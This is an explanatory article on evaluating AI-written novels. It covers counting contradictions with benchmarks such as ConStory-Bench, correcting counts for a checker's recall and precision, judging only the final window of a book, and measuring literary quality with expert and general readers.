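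Li and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish errors from contradictions that serve a purpose, such as a surprise ending. The person confirming a pair therefore needs to have read the whole story.

The last step before counting is to merge duplicates. When Wan and Chen planted contradictions in stories, their checker reported each one under about four subtypes on average. Without merging, the total could be several times too high.

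### From a list to a density

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues divide the number of errors by the length. For a story with $e$ errors and $w$ words, the error density is

$$\text{density} = \frac{e}{w / 10{,}000}$$

Adjusting for story length makes a big difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 Reasoning and its older GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's averaged 1,241. GPT-5 therefore made about 0.1 errors per 10,000 words, and GPT-4o made about 0.7.

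The benchmark's official figures are slightly different, 0.113 and 0.711, because Li and colleagues compute a density for each story and then average the densities. Their own worked example instead divides all the errors by all the words. Its five stories have 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, with 2, 3, 1, 0 and 0 errors respectively. Dividing the totals gives 1.83 errors per 10,000 words, while averaging the five densities gives 1.43.

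The choice can change how models compare. LongWriter-Zero, a model trained to produce long texts, and xAI's Grok 4 have almost the same official density, about 0.67. Dividing average errors by average length instead gives 0.40 for LongWriter-Zero and 0.69 for Grok 4. A single error in a 500-word story gives it a density of 20, so a few very short stories can dominate an average of densities. Dividing total errors by total length is safer when story lengths vary a lot.

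The count also depends on what the evaluator treats as one error. According to Wan and Chen, the benchmark's released code counts the subtypes in which the checker found at least one error. A story in which five characters change eye colour would score the same as a story in which one does. A story's count also can't exceed 19, the number of subtypes, so a 100,000-word novel could never score above 1.9 per 10,000 words, however many contradictions it contained. For a novel, the evaluator should count each contradiction separately.

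### A score that rewards length

Density has a weakness that Li and colleagues wanted to fix. An 800-word story and an 8,000-word story with no errors both score zero, although the longer one is a bigger achievement, and only the longer one does what the prompt asked. So they added a second score,

$$Q = \frac{w}{1 + e}$$

They rank all the models by $Q$ on each prompt and average each model's ranks, with 1 as the best possible result.

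One problem with this score is that length can make up for contradictions. A 9,000-word story with one contradiction scores 4,500, which beats a 4,000-word story with none. The first contradiction also halves the score, while the tenth lowers it by only 9%.

| System (2025) | Average words | Errors per story | Error density | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 | 3.05 |
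| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 | 4.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6,237 | 0.27 | 0.537 | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 | 10.89 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 13,393 | 0.53 | 0.669 | 5.45 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 | 13.38 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 | 17.59 |
| DOME | 8,399 | 0.84 | 1.033 | 6.94 |

DOME, a system that plans and writes a story in many steps, has almost twice the error density of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Its average rank is still much better because its stories are more than twice as long, so a reader who used average rank to measure consistency would pick the wrong system.

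It is better to report density and length together. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same checker, does this so that a model doesn't look consistent just because it wrote much less than the prompt asked for. Wan and Chen go further and score only stories within 20% of the target length.

### What the benchmark found

GPT-5 Reasoning had the lowest error density of the 2025 models by a wide margin. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with about 0.30, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a group of Chinese models with downloadable weights, all between 0.52 and 0.56. MiniMax-M1 and LongAlign-13B had the highest densities, about 3.5, and their stories averaged less than 1,700 words. Most models made more errors when they started from a bare premise than when they had an opening or an outline. GPT-5 instead did worst when it had to join a given beginning to a given ending.

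The two largest classes for most models were "factual details" and "timeline and plot". Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a density of 0.224 for factual details and 0.128 for timeline and plot, but only 0.017 for characterisation. These figures are good enough to show which classes are largest, but not much more, because the densities of the five classes don't add up to the overall density for most models and the paper doesn't explain why.

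Errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The 0.97 figure probably comes from averages over groups of stories of similar length, since most of DeepSeek's individual stories had no errors.

A test that stops early can therefore miss many contradictions. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) followed stories that models told step by step in simulated worlds, for up to 20 steps. Stopping after ten steps would have missed 37% of the contradictions in a group of Qwen models and 56% in a group of frontier models, compared with half if contradictions appeared at a steady rate. Short tests may thus overstate coherence most for the strongest models. Contradictions about time were the most common kind in both groups. Those about identity and relationships tended to appear early, and those about a character's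 condition or the facts of the world came later.

Li and colleagues say that contradictions tend to fall around the middle of a story, between 40% and 60% of the way through, but their own averages are mostly lower. For six of the seven subtypes they report, the first passage comes on average 20% to 24% of the way through and the contradicting one 34% to 49%. Two passages picked at random would on average be 33% and 67% of the way through, so these contradictions come earlier than chance would predict. Models may establish most of their facts in the opening scenes and contradict them soon afterwards, or the checker may read the second half less carefully. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, so an evaluator shouldn't search only the middle.

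### Are models less certain when they make an error?

A language model chooses each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) from a range of candidates with different probabilities. Li and colleagues measured how uncertain this choice was with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of candidate $i$. If one word has probability 1, the entropy is 0. If two words each have probability 1/2, it is 1, and if four each have probability 1/4, it is 2.

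In stories by a small Qwen3 model, the average entropy was 1.07 over the whole text and 19% higher, at 1.28, in the passages with errors. For a larger Qwen3 model, the difference was 12%. Li and colleagues suggest that a writing system could stop and check its facts whenever entropy gets too high.

Entropy might help find contradictions, but Li and colleagues compared errors with the text as a whole. Contradictions usually involve names, dates, numbers and colours, which are hard to predict even when they are right. For example, "She was born in" has many plausible continuations the first time it appears. A fairer test would compare wrong dates with correct dates. Measuring entropy also requires access to the model's probabilities, which an evaluator with only a finished novel doesn't have.

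### Results for models from 2026

The benchmark's leaderboard has not kept up with new models. Li and colleagues last updated it on 5 March 2026, with GPT-5 Reasoning still in first place.

The newest available results are from September 2026, when Wan and Chen tested GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 of the benchmark's prompts. When each model wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, Luna made 7.96 contradictions per 10,000 words and DeepSeek made 9.29. The benchmark's released code counts by subtype, which gives 5.43 for Luna and 6.23 for DeepSeek. Luna's 5.43 is about 48 times GPT-5's score of 0.113.

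The measured rate of contradictions was 48 times as high for a newer OpenAI model as for an older one, probably because the measurement changed. A real increase that large would be very odd. Wan and Chen used a different model as the checker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and changed the checker's instructions. In one of their comparisons, changing how the instructions marked the chapters to check nearly tripled the number of reported contradictions, while the share of reports that were correct stayed about the same.

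The new checker can't be the whole explanation, though. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its checker, on 200 stories by GPT-5. The error density was 0.185 with the paper's own memory system and 0.955 with Mem0, a general-purpose one, both far below Luna's. The instructions and the way the models wrote the stories also differed between the two papers. Error densities from different papers aren't comparable until somebody tests stories from old and new models with the same checker and the same instructions.

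Comparisons within one study are more useful. Luna made fewer contradictions than DeepSeek in Wan and Chen's test, and the types of error were much the same as in 2025. Errors in timeline and plot, together with errors in factual details, made up 71% of Luna's total. The most common subtype was mismatched quantities, at 1.55 per 10,000 words, followed by broken rules of the story's world.

### Looking for a single plot hole

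In another method, Ahuja and colleagues asked models whether a short story had a plot hole and, if so, which sentences conflicted. To make the test stories, they divided an existing story into three acts, listed facts from the first act and chose one of moderate importance. A model rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. For example, if the first act says that a prince can't swim, he might swim across a river in the third.

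The best system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second pass to check its own reports, scored 0.68 at locating the errors, the same as the English majors who took the test. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best score by any model was 0.53, barely above the 0.51 for always answering "no error". These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer checker that Wan and Chen tested found nearly all of a set of conspicuous contradictions in much longer texts.

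Models wrongly reported a plot hole when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be nice. They also lost track of which characters were alive, and some treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical error. In one story, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction when a character said he "will not try any suit more than once" and then tried several different suits.

Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best detector on fairy tales and on language models' modern retellings of them. It reported an error in 14% of the originals and in 27% to 53% of the retellings, depending on the model. Some of the reports about the originals are probably false alarms, but because the same detector read both versions, false alarms are less likely to explain the increase. The detector also found errors in summaries. In one tale, a dragon goes to sleep for a year, but his brothers wake him and he chases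 the prince. The summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chases the prince when the dragon should still be asleep.

This method is good at catching contradictions of an early fact that later events depend on. But it gives only one yes-or-no answer per story, which is of little use for a 100,000-word novel, where the answer would nearly always be yes. The test also contains only contradictions of facts from the first act, so a high score is weak evidence that the method catches errors that begin later.

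### Ledgers and questions

A ledger can catch conflicts between passages that look nothing alike. A search for similar sentences will probably find two descriptions of Dorian's eyes, but it may not connect a secret in chapter 4 with a character who acts on it in chapter 19. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger with fields for who knows a fact, when an event happened, when the reader learns of it, and whether a narrative promise has been fulfilled.

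They tested it on five serialised books, with 176 questions that each needed evidence from at least two chapters. A reader model using their ledger answered 90% correctly. It answered 57% correctly with Graphiti, a general-purpose system that also records when facts were true, and 18% with ordinary text search, which supplied the most similar passages. On 110 such questions about public-domain books, the ledger's lead over Graphiti was smaller, at 71% to 58%. The team works for the audio-fiction company Pocket FM. Its scoring rule accepted an answer that covered half of the important words in the reference answer, though it applied the same rule to every system.

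In the same test, the reader model answered only 36% of questions correctly when it received the ledger's contents without a search for the relevant entries, even though the facts were in the ledger. An evaluator who pastes a 20,000-word ledger into a prompt and asks for contradictions may get a similarly poor result.

A ledger helps a checker find contradictions only in details that someone has recorded. If nobody recorded that a window faces east, the checker can't use the ledger to catch a later passage where it faces west. A wrong entry can also make a correct passage look like an error.

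An evaluator can also check for contradictions by asking a model the same question about each half of the book, such as how old Mara's brother is. If the answers differ by more than the passing of time explains, there may be a contradiction. The model should see only one half at a time, because if it sees both, it may give only one of the two answers. This method works well for facts with short answers and is easy to repeat after a revision. Like a ledger, it is limited to the facts someone thought to include, so it can miss contradictions the evaluator didn't ask about.

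In *Assessing Story Coherence of Long Narratives using Large Language Models*, Stubler (2025) built automated versions of this idea and tested them on 120 books of more than 150,000 tokens each. The methods turn a book into a graph of its characters, places and events, then check whether a new passage fits it. One method generates questions about what the passage assumes. The graph methods could tell coherent samples from incoherent ones, while a single prompt containing the whole book and the passage could not. However, the output is a score out of ten for causal, thematic and cultural coherence, which can show that a chapter doesn't belong but doesn't count contradictions. At least one method also summarises the passage before checking it, which could remove a detail like eye colour.

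### Motives and endings

All these methods are weakest on parts of coherence other than consistency, such as motive. Suppose Mara sells the bakery in chapter 30 and the book gives no reason. A search for conflicts finds nothing, because no earlier passage contradicts the sale. Now suppose she refuses to sell for 29 chapters while the book shows her growing tired of the bakery. A checker may report the refusals and the sale as a contradiction, even though the book has prepared the reader for the change. Ahuja and colleagues found that models often misread motives in this way.

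ConStory-Bench has error subtypes for effects without causes and for broken causal logic, but none for motives. To assess motives, an evaluator can list the ten or so decisions that turn the plot and write down the reasons the text gives before each one. Several readers can then judge whether those reasons are enough. The evaluator should keep these judgments separate from the count of contradictions.

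Endings are a little easier, because a ledger can list the plot elements a story still has to resolve. In Wan and Chen's system, the writing model adds an entry whenever it plants a clue or raises a question, and removes the entry when a later chapter deals with it. In 10,000-word stories, DeepSeek-V4-Flash abandoned 0.33 plot elements per 10,000 words with the ledger, compared with 0.63 when it wrote in one go. But GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned more with the ledger, 1.02 compared with 0.71.

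Even a complete list doesn't show which threads a story needed to close. One of Wan and Chen's 100,000-word stories ended with six entries still open. In one of them, a man rings a magic bell to take two winters of grief from a widow, who walks away lighter without knowing that she has lost anything. According to the ledger, he will want more. A reader could call that a loose thread or a good, sinister ending. The practical approach is to find the last mention of every promise and have a person decide whether it was kept, dropped or deliberately left open. In the first book of a planned series, many may be left open on purpose.

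## How to test the count and extend it to whole novels

If a checker reports ten contradictions in a novel, the book might have five or thirty, because some reports may be false alarms and the checker has probably missed some real errors. An evaluator can estimate both kinds of mistake by planting errors in the book and seeing which ones the checker finds.

### Planting errors

The best place to plant errors is the novel under test, because a checker that does well on short fairy tales may do badly on a thriller with forty characters. The evaluator first runs the checker on the original, then makes copies and changes one later mention of a fact in each. If chapter 2 says that Mara's oven holds twelve loaves, one copy might say sixteen in chapter 3, another in chapter 12 and another in chapter 30. Comparing the checker's results on the three copies shows whether the error is harder to find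 when it is farther from the original fact. The evaluator then does the same with other classes of error, such as a wrong date, a broken rule of the story's world, or a character knowing something too early.

*LongNovel* (2026) plants errors in summaries of novels, not in the novels themselves, but some of its method also applies to full novels. Models start from the names, organisations and numbers in a human-written summary, then rewrite it using a separate instruction for each of eight types of error. The separate instructions keep the planted errors from being mostly wrong names. Two annotators checked the results by comparing altered summaries with sound ones and with the source text. Their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902. A check like this is worthwhile because people rejected about 30% of the errors that Ahuja and colleagues planted.

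Some copies should contain control passages that look like planted errors but contradict nothing, such as a new sentence in chapter 30 that correctly gives the oven's capacity as twelve loaves. If the checker reports one of these as a contradiction, that is a false alarm.

Measuring recall well takes a lot of planted errors. If a checker's true recall is 0.55, a test with 30 planted errors will usually give a figure between 0.37 and 0.73. With 100, the figure will usually fall between 0.45 and 0.65.

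### Correcting the count

Multiplying the number of reports by the precision gives the number of real contradictions among them. Dividing that by the recall estimates how many the whole book contains:

$$\text{true errors} \approx \text{reported} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The o4-mini checker in ConStory-Bench had a precision of 0.884 and a recall of 0.55 on planted errors. If it reports ten contradictions in a book, the estimated total is 10 × 0.884 / 0.55, or about 16. About nine of the ten reports are real, and the checker missed about seven other contradictions.

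Correcting each class of error separately is better. In the test by Li and colleagues, the checker had precision of 0.845 and recall of 0.625 for factual details, and 0.816 and 0.60 for timeline and plot. If six of the ten reports are about factual details and four are about the timeline, the estimate drops from 16 to about 14. The overall recall is lower because it includes errors of style, most of which the checker missed.

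Precision measured on planted errors can overstate the checker's precision on an ordinary book. The test stories had an average of five planted errors each, and the checker raised 72 false alarms in 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. If the stories had instead averaged 0.5 real errors each, a checker with the same recall and false-alarm rate would find 0.275 real errors and raise 0.36 false alarms per story, so its precision would be only 0.43. The simplest solution is for a person to check every report. The evaluator can then divide the number of confirmed contradictions by the recall, without adjusting for precision.

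When the checker reports no contradictions, the formula always gives zero, even if the checker missed some. With a recall of 0.55, a checker has a 20% chance of missing both contradictions in a book that has two, and a 9% chance of missing all three in a book that has three. In the tests for *ConWriter*, o4-mini found no errors in twenty short stories by GPT-5.4-nano, but this doesn't show that there were none.

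### Comparing two checkers

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, which would make the measured recall too high and the corrected count too low. Another way to estimate the total is to compare the real errors that two checkers find.

Say that one checker finds 40 confirmed contradictions, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The first checker found 12 of the second checker's 20, or 60%. If those 20 are a fair sample of all the contradictions in the book, the first checker found about 60% of the total, which is then 40 / 0.6, or about 67. In general, if the checkers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ contradictions and share $m$ of them, the total is

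$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 20}{12} \approx 67$$

The two lists contain 48 different contradictions, so about 19 are missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough. It would have been 89 with nine shared contradictions, or 53 with fifteen. It will be too high if two reports of the same contradiction are mistaken for reports of different ones.

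A bigger problem is that two checkers often find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. Imagine a book with 100 contradictions, half of them easy to find and half hard. The first checker finds 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 40. The second finds 35% and 5%, for a total of 20. On average, they would share 12.5, nearly all of them easy, so the formula gives 64 instead of 100. The estimate is too low because the second checker's list overrepresents the errors that the first checker is good at finding.

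Wan and Chen ran the same judge twice on 20 stories, once with markers showing which chapters to check and once without, and went through all the reports by hand. Of the confirmed errors that turned up in either run, one run found about 38% and the other about 91%, so about 29% turned up in both. By the formula, the two runs together missed about one error in six. The true share is probably higher, because both runs used the same model and so probably missed many of the same errors.

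It helps to use checkers that work differently, such as a model and a careful human reader. In Li and colleagues' test, the novelists did worst on factual details, the class of error on which the model did best. But if two checkers specialise in different errors, they find too few of the same ones, and the estimate comes out too high. Estimating each class separately reduces this problem.

### Why density falls in a long book

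A checker's recall may also change with the length of the book. Wan and Chen found signs of this when they had a judge read whole stories by an early version of their writing system. They used 20 prompts and counted both individual contradictions and subtypes with at least one error.

| Target length (words) | Contradictions per story | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Subtypes per story | Subtypes per 10,000 words |
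|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.7 | 1.78 | 3.1 | 1.47 |
| 50,000 | 6.8 | 1.32 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 9.3 | 0.91 | 5.1 | 0.50 |

Measured by subtype, the density fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again by 100,000. Wan and Chen think this happened because the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. If the drop were real, the system would have become almost three times as consistent when it wrote a book five times as long.

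Part of the drop comes from counting subtypes, because a second error of the same subtype adds nothing to the total. When each contradiction counts separately, the density still falls sharply, by 26% and then by 31%.

Wan and Chen did not count the errors in these stories by hand, so their claim that the writing had not improved is an inference. It is plausible because the steady fall disappeared when they changed how the judge counted. With the new method, stories that a DeepSeek model wrote from a running summary had 10.9, 11.5 and 11.8 contradictions per 10,000 words at the same three lengths.

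Some kinds of judging don't get harder as texts get longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of four models with those of experts. The models' accuracy tended to fall with length for scientific surveys and for one set of research reports, but not for creative writing, where some models did better on longer texts. However, the creative texts averaged only about 3,500 tokens, and the models just had to choose the better of two, which, unlike counting, doesn't require a complete list of errors.

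### Counting only the last 10,000 words

Wan and Chen give the judge the whole book but ask it to count errors in only a small part.

1. Insert a marker about 10,000 words before the end. In a 100,000-word book with 40 chapters, Wan and Chen put it before the last four.
2. Give the judge the full text, including everything before the marker.
3. Tell it to report a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. The earlier passage can be anywhere before that.
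4. Require an exact quotation of the later passage, and leave out any report whose quotation comes from before the marker.
5. Divide the number of contradictions by the number of words after the marker.

If the oven holds twelve loaves in chapter 2 and sixteen in chapter 38, this counts as a contradiction. If it holds sixteen in chapter 20 instead, this is just as much of a mistake but doesn't count. The judge therefore has to list errors from about the same amount of text whether the book has 20,000 words or 100,000.

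When an evaluator compares two systems, the windows must also be about the same size, because a smaller window makes the density look higher. At 20,000 words, the last seven chapters came to about 10,500 words for one of Wan and Chen's systems but only 9,300 for another, so they used eight chapters for the second system.

Abandoned plot elements are an exception. The judge looks for them in the whole book, but Wan and Chen still divide by the words in the window, so longer books look worse. In GPT-5.6 Luna's stories, these elements made up 15% of all reported errors at 10,000 words and 26% at 100,000. To avoid penalizing longer books, an evaluator can report abandoned elements separately and divide their count by the length of the whole book.

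The last 10,000 words may also not be typical. By then the book has established more facts that it could contradict, but it may introduce fewer new ones. To cover a whole 100,000-word novel, an evaluator can divide it into ten windows of 10,000 words and check each one against everything before it. The results can be added up without counting any contradiction twice, because its later passage falls in only one window. With a separate prompt for each of the five classes of error, the judge would read about 2.75 million words, compared with 500,000 if each prompt covered the book once. Wan and Chen judged only the final window, so this extension still needs testing.

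### Can the judge still find the first chapter?

The method works only if the judge can connect a passage near the end with one from much earlier. To test this, Wan and Chen inserted one pair of contradictory statements into each copy of the generated stories. They always put the later statement in the final window and the earlier one just before that window, halfway through the preceding text, or in the opening chapter.

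For each of four story lengths, they made 30 copies with a contradictory pair of statements and six with a consistent pair as a control, 144 in all. Both statements in a pair contained the same marker, which appeared nowhere else in the story, so a program could search for it in the judge's output.

The judge's recall was 99%, and it did not fall as the two statements moved further apart. In an earlier trial, a weaker judge's recall was 93% at 10,000 to 20,000 words but only 53% at 50,000 to 100,000. That drop alone would lower the measured density by 43%, so an evaluator who changes the judge should repeat the test.

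Because the planted statements were so conspicuous, putting 0.99 into the correction formula for an ordinary book would probably give too low a count.

The judge reported a problem with 79% of the control pairs, mostly a shift in style caused by the inserted text. It wrongly reported 25% of the control pairs as contradictions of the type under test. The share of its reports that are real can't be calculated from that rate alone, because it also depends on how many real errors there are to find, as with o4-mini. Wan and Chen treat the results as a diagnostic, not an exact count.

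### Different judges give different densities

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of writing model. The gap between GPT-5's density (about 0.1) and GPT-5.6 Luna's (about 5.4) could come from the writing model, the judge or the judge's instructions.

*ConWriter* helps separate these causes because it kept o4-mini as the judge and followed the original protocol. It also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the models in Wan and Chen's study. The table shows results for models writing without a special memory or checking system.

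| Writing model | Source | Judge | Stories | Error density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Li and colleagues | o4-mini | 1,990 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 | *ConWriter* | o4-mini | 20 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | *ConWriter* | o4-mini | 20 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Wan and Chen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, new instructions | 100 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Wan and Chen | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, new instructions | 100 | 5.4 |

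In the *ConWriter* tests, DeepSeek's error density was about three times GPT-5's. But DeepSeek's density was about nine times as high in Wan and Chen's study as in *ConWriter*, so most of the difference between 0.1 and 5.4 probably comes from how the two studies measured errors.

The studies also used different prompts. Wan and Chen used only prompts that give a bare premise, which tend to produce more errors, while *ConWriter* used five prompts of each of the benchmark's four types. DeepSeek scored 1.3 on *ConWriter*'s five bare-premise stories, which reduces the ninefold difference to just under fivefold. The *ConWriter* figures are also based on very few errors, as the densities and word counts imply 16 reported errors for DeepSeek and five for GPT-5.

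Correcting for recall and precision doesn't make the two judges agree. With o4-mini's figures from the planted-error test, DeepSeek's 0.66 becomes about 1.1. If that were the true density, only about one in six of the errors the new judge reports would be real. Alternatively, o4-mini may find far fewer than 55% of the errors that models make by accident, and both explanations may be partly true.

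*ConWriter* did not test Luna, so it can't show whether Luna is more consistent than GPT-5. To compare old and new models, an evaluator can keep a fixed set of old stories and run them through every new judge. Any published density should also come with the judge's name, version and exact instructions.

### Signs of a bad count

**Error density tends to fall as stories get longer.** In the *ConWriter* tests, seven of the nine models had a lower density when they had to write at least 12,000 words than when they had to write at least 3,000. The paper's possible explanations include the small sample and the smaller effect of a few errors on the density of a longer text. But the judge may also have missed more errors in the longer stories. Planting the same errors in stories of both lengths would test this.

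**The checker reports intended twists.** This is especially likely when an evaluator counts only reports from the end of a book, where many mysteries are solved. To test for it, an evaluator can run the checker on a published mystery and see how many of its reports are about the solution. A little-known book is better, since the plot of a famous one may be in the model's training data.

**The results change between runs.** Chen and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two pieces of creative writing, then asked again with the order swapped. Depending on the model, 11% to 79% of the second verdicts conflicted with the first. A count of the contradictions in a story can be unstable too, and Wan and Chen judged each set of stories only once, so their results don't show how much their judge varies.

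An evaluator who repeats a count should compare which contradictions each run found, as well as the totals. If two runs each find ten real contradictions but only three are on both lists, the two-checker formula gives an estimated total of about 33, even though the matching counts look stable.

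## How to measure literary quality with human readers

A novel can pass every check for contradictions and still be dull. To find out how good the writing is, an evaluator needs readers. The result depends on who they are, how much of the book they read, what they are asked to judge, whether they know who wrote it, and how the evaluator combines their answers.

### Who reads

The choice of readers can reverse the result, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They asked 28 writers from leading American graduate writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers got 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and an outline of what should happen. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5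 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human excerpt and one AI excerpt imitating the same author.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each. Each version wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, for another 90 pairs.

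Three of the 28 writers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work, and the general readers came from a pool of 516 college graduates on an online platform. The readers did not know where the excerpts came from. They picked the better-written excerpt and, in a separate task, the one closer to the original author's style. The total was 10,920 judgments, half of them about quality.

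| Readers | AI model | Odds ratio for quality | Share choosing the AI excerpt | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| General | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Expert | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds ratio in this table is the odds that a reader chooses the AI excerpt, divided by the odds that they choose the human one. If $p$ is the share of choices that go to the AI excerpt, then

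$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio above 1 favours the AI. Because of the square, these ratios make preferences look stronger than they are. At 0.13, experts chose the human excerpt 73% of the time, which is less than three to one, although the ratio looks like eight to one and the paper itself refers to "six- to eight-fold preferences". The first two percentages in the table come from this formula. The other two come from the paper and are consistent with the formula.

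Experts preferred the human writing to that of prompted models, while general readers preferred the models' writing, so an evaluator who asked only one group would have missed the disagreement. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI writing, though the experts' preference was modest (95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63% of choices).

Kappa measures how far readers agree with each other beyond what chance would give:

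$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two readers agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The general readers chose the prompted models' excerpts 57% of the time. If they had picked at random at that rate, two of them would have agreed on 0.57² + 0.43², or about 51%, of the pairs. A kappa of 0.08 means they agreed on about 55%. For the experts, chance agreement was about 61% and actual agreement about 77%.

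After fine-tuning, the experts' choices were split much more evenly between human and AI excerpts, yet their agreement rose to a kappa of 0.67. They agreed on the better excerpt in about 84% of pairs, sometimes choosing the human one and sometimes the AI one. So experts can agree closely about quality even when they have no strong collective preference for human or AI writing.

If literary quality means how good competent readers judge a text to be, experts are the natural choice. But these 28 experts were a narrow group who all lived in the United States, had similar training, and were judging one another's work. General readers' judgments are better evidence of what the book-buying public would choose. When an evaluator can afford both groups, it makes sense to use both and report their judgments separately.

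More recent tests with the general public also favour the AI. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on a blog. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, Lawrence and three other professionals wrote half of them and ChatGPT 5, a 2025 model, wrote the rest. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author* reports that visitors preferred the AI stories. In March 2026, more than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, and 54% preferred the AI passages. Anyone could take either quiz, so the results are mostly evidence about general readers. It is less certain whether experts would still choose human writing 73% of the time against a late-2026 model without fine-tuning.

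### How much they read

Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for using short excerpts. First, a writer has to sustain voice, style and quality throughout a longer work, so a short passage is a fair sample of them. Second, models could not yet write coherent long narratives. The second reason is weaker now, since the systems that Wan and Chen tested in 2026 write stories of 100,000 words, although these contain many contradictions.

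The first reason is partly right. An excerpt can show whether the sentences are good. But 450 words is less than half of 1% of a 100,000-word novel, which is too little to show whether a character changes convincingly or the ending has any force. It also can't show long-range coherence or reveal repetition across chapters. A scene in which Mara sweeps a floor that is already clean may be moving in an excerpt, but readers will tire of it if she does it in nine chapters.

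The choice of excerpt also affects readers' ratings. In *Towards A "Novel" Benchmark*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected English and Chinese fiction by humans, by models and by the two together, and had people evaluate it on ten measures, from the whole work down to small details. The models' fiction tended to start well and end badly. If this is still true of newer models, readers who see only the opening chapter will overrate a generated novel more than a human-written one.

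Having every reader read the whole book is expensive. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes six hours and 40 minutes. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid general readers about $15 an hour, or $100 per reader for a novel of that length. They paid experts $75 for ten quality comparisons, which involved reading up to 9,000 words. At that rate per word, an expert would cost about $830 per novel.

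Evaluators can reduce the amount of reading by taking passages of perhaps 2,000 words from the beginning, middle and end, at the same relative positions in every book. Readers of the later passages will need a summary of the story so far. Sampling would catch prose that gets worse over the book, but a summary can't build the attachment to a character that makes a death scene work. So at least a few people should read the whole book, and the evaluator should record where anyone gives up.

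### What they are asked

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers which excerpt was "better written overall" and let them decide what that meant. The wording of the question affected the results. When general readers compared prompted models' writing with human writing, they chose the AI 57% of the time for quality but only about 51% of the time for closeness to the original author's style.

Quality and originality can diverge even further. In *How Creative is AI writing?* (2026), Asano and Bastos took the openings of 25 Japanese stories by professional and amateur writers and gave each four endings. The story's author wrote one, ChatGPT-4 wrote another from the opening alone and a third from detailed instructions, and the author edited a ChatGPT-4 ending to produce the fourth. Fifty-eight people with a background in creative writing ranked the endings without knowing which was which.

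The edited AI endings ranked highest for quality, followed by the authors' own endings, those from detailed instructions, and those from the opening alone. But the edited endings ranked last for originality. An evaluator who asked about only one of these would have recommended or rejected editing AI endings depending on which one they chose.

The differences in quality between the types of ending were small compared with how much the rankings varied within each type. Only the difference between the edited endings and those written from the opening alone was statistically significant. Rankings also don't show how far apart endings are in quality, since an ending ranked second may have narrowly missed first place or been far behind. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI mostly makes quality more uniform and does little to raise it. That could still help weak writers, who have more bad endings to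 avoid.

Another approach replaces the overall verdict with a checklist. The best-known is the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which Chakrabarty published with a different team in 2024. It adapts a psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no questions for experts, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Stories by professional writers passed far more of the questions than stories by the models of that time. Unlike an overall vote, a checklist shows where a story fails. But adding up the passes treats every question as equally important, and the writer of a brilliant story may have chosen to fail several of them. One of the questions concerns coherence, so an evaluator who wants separate scores should leave it out of the quality total.

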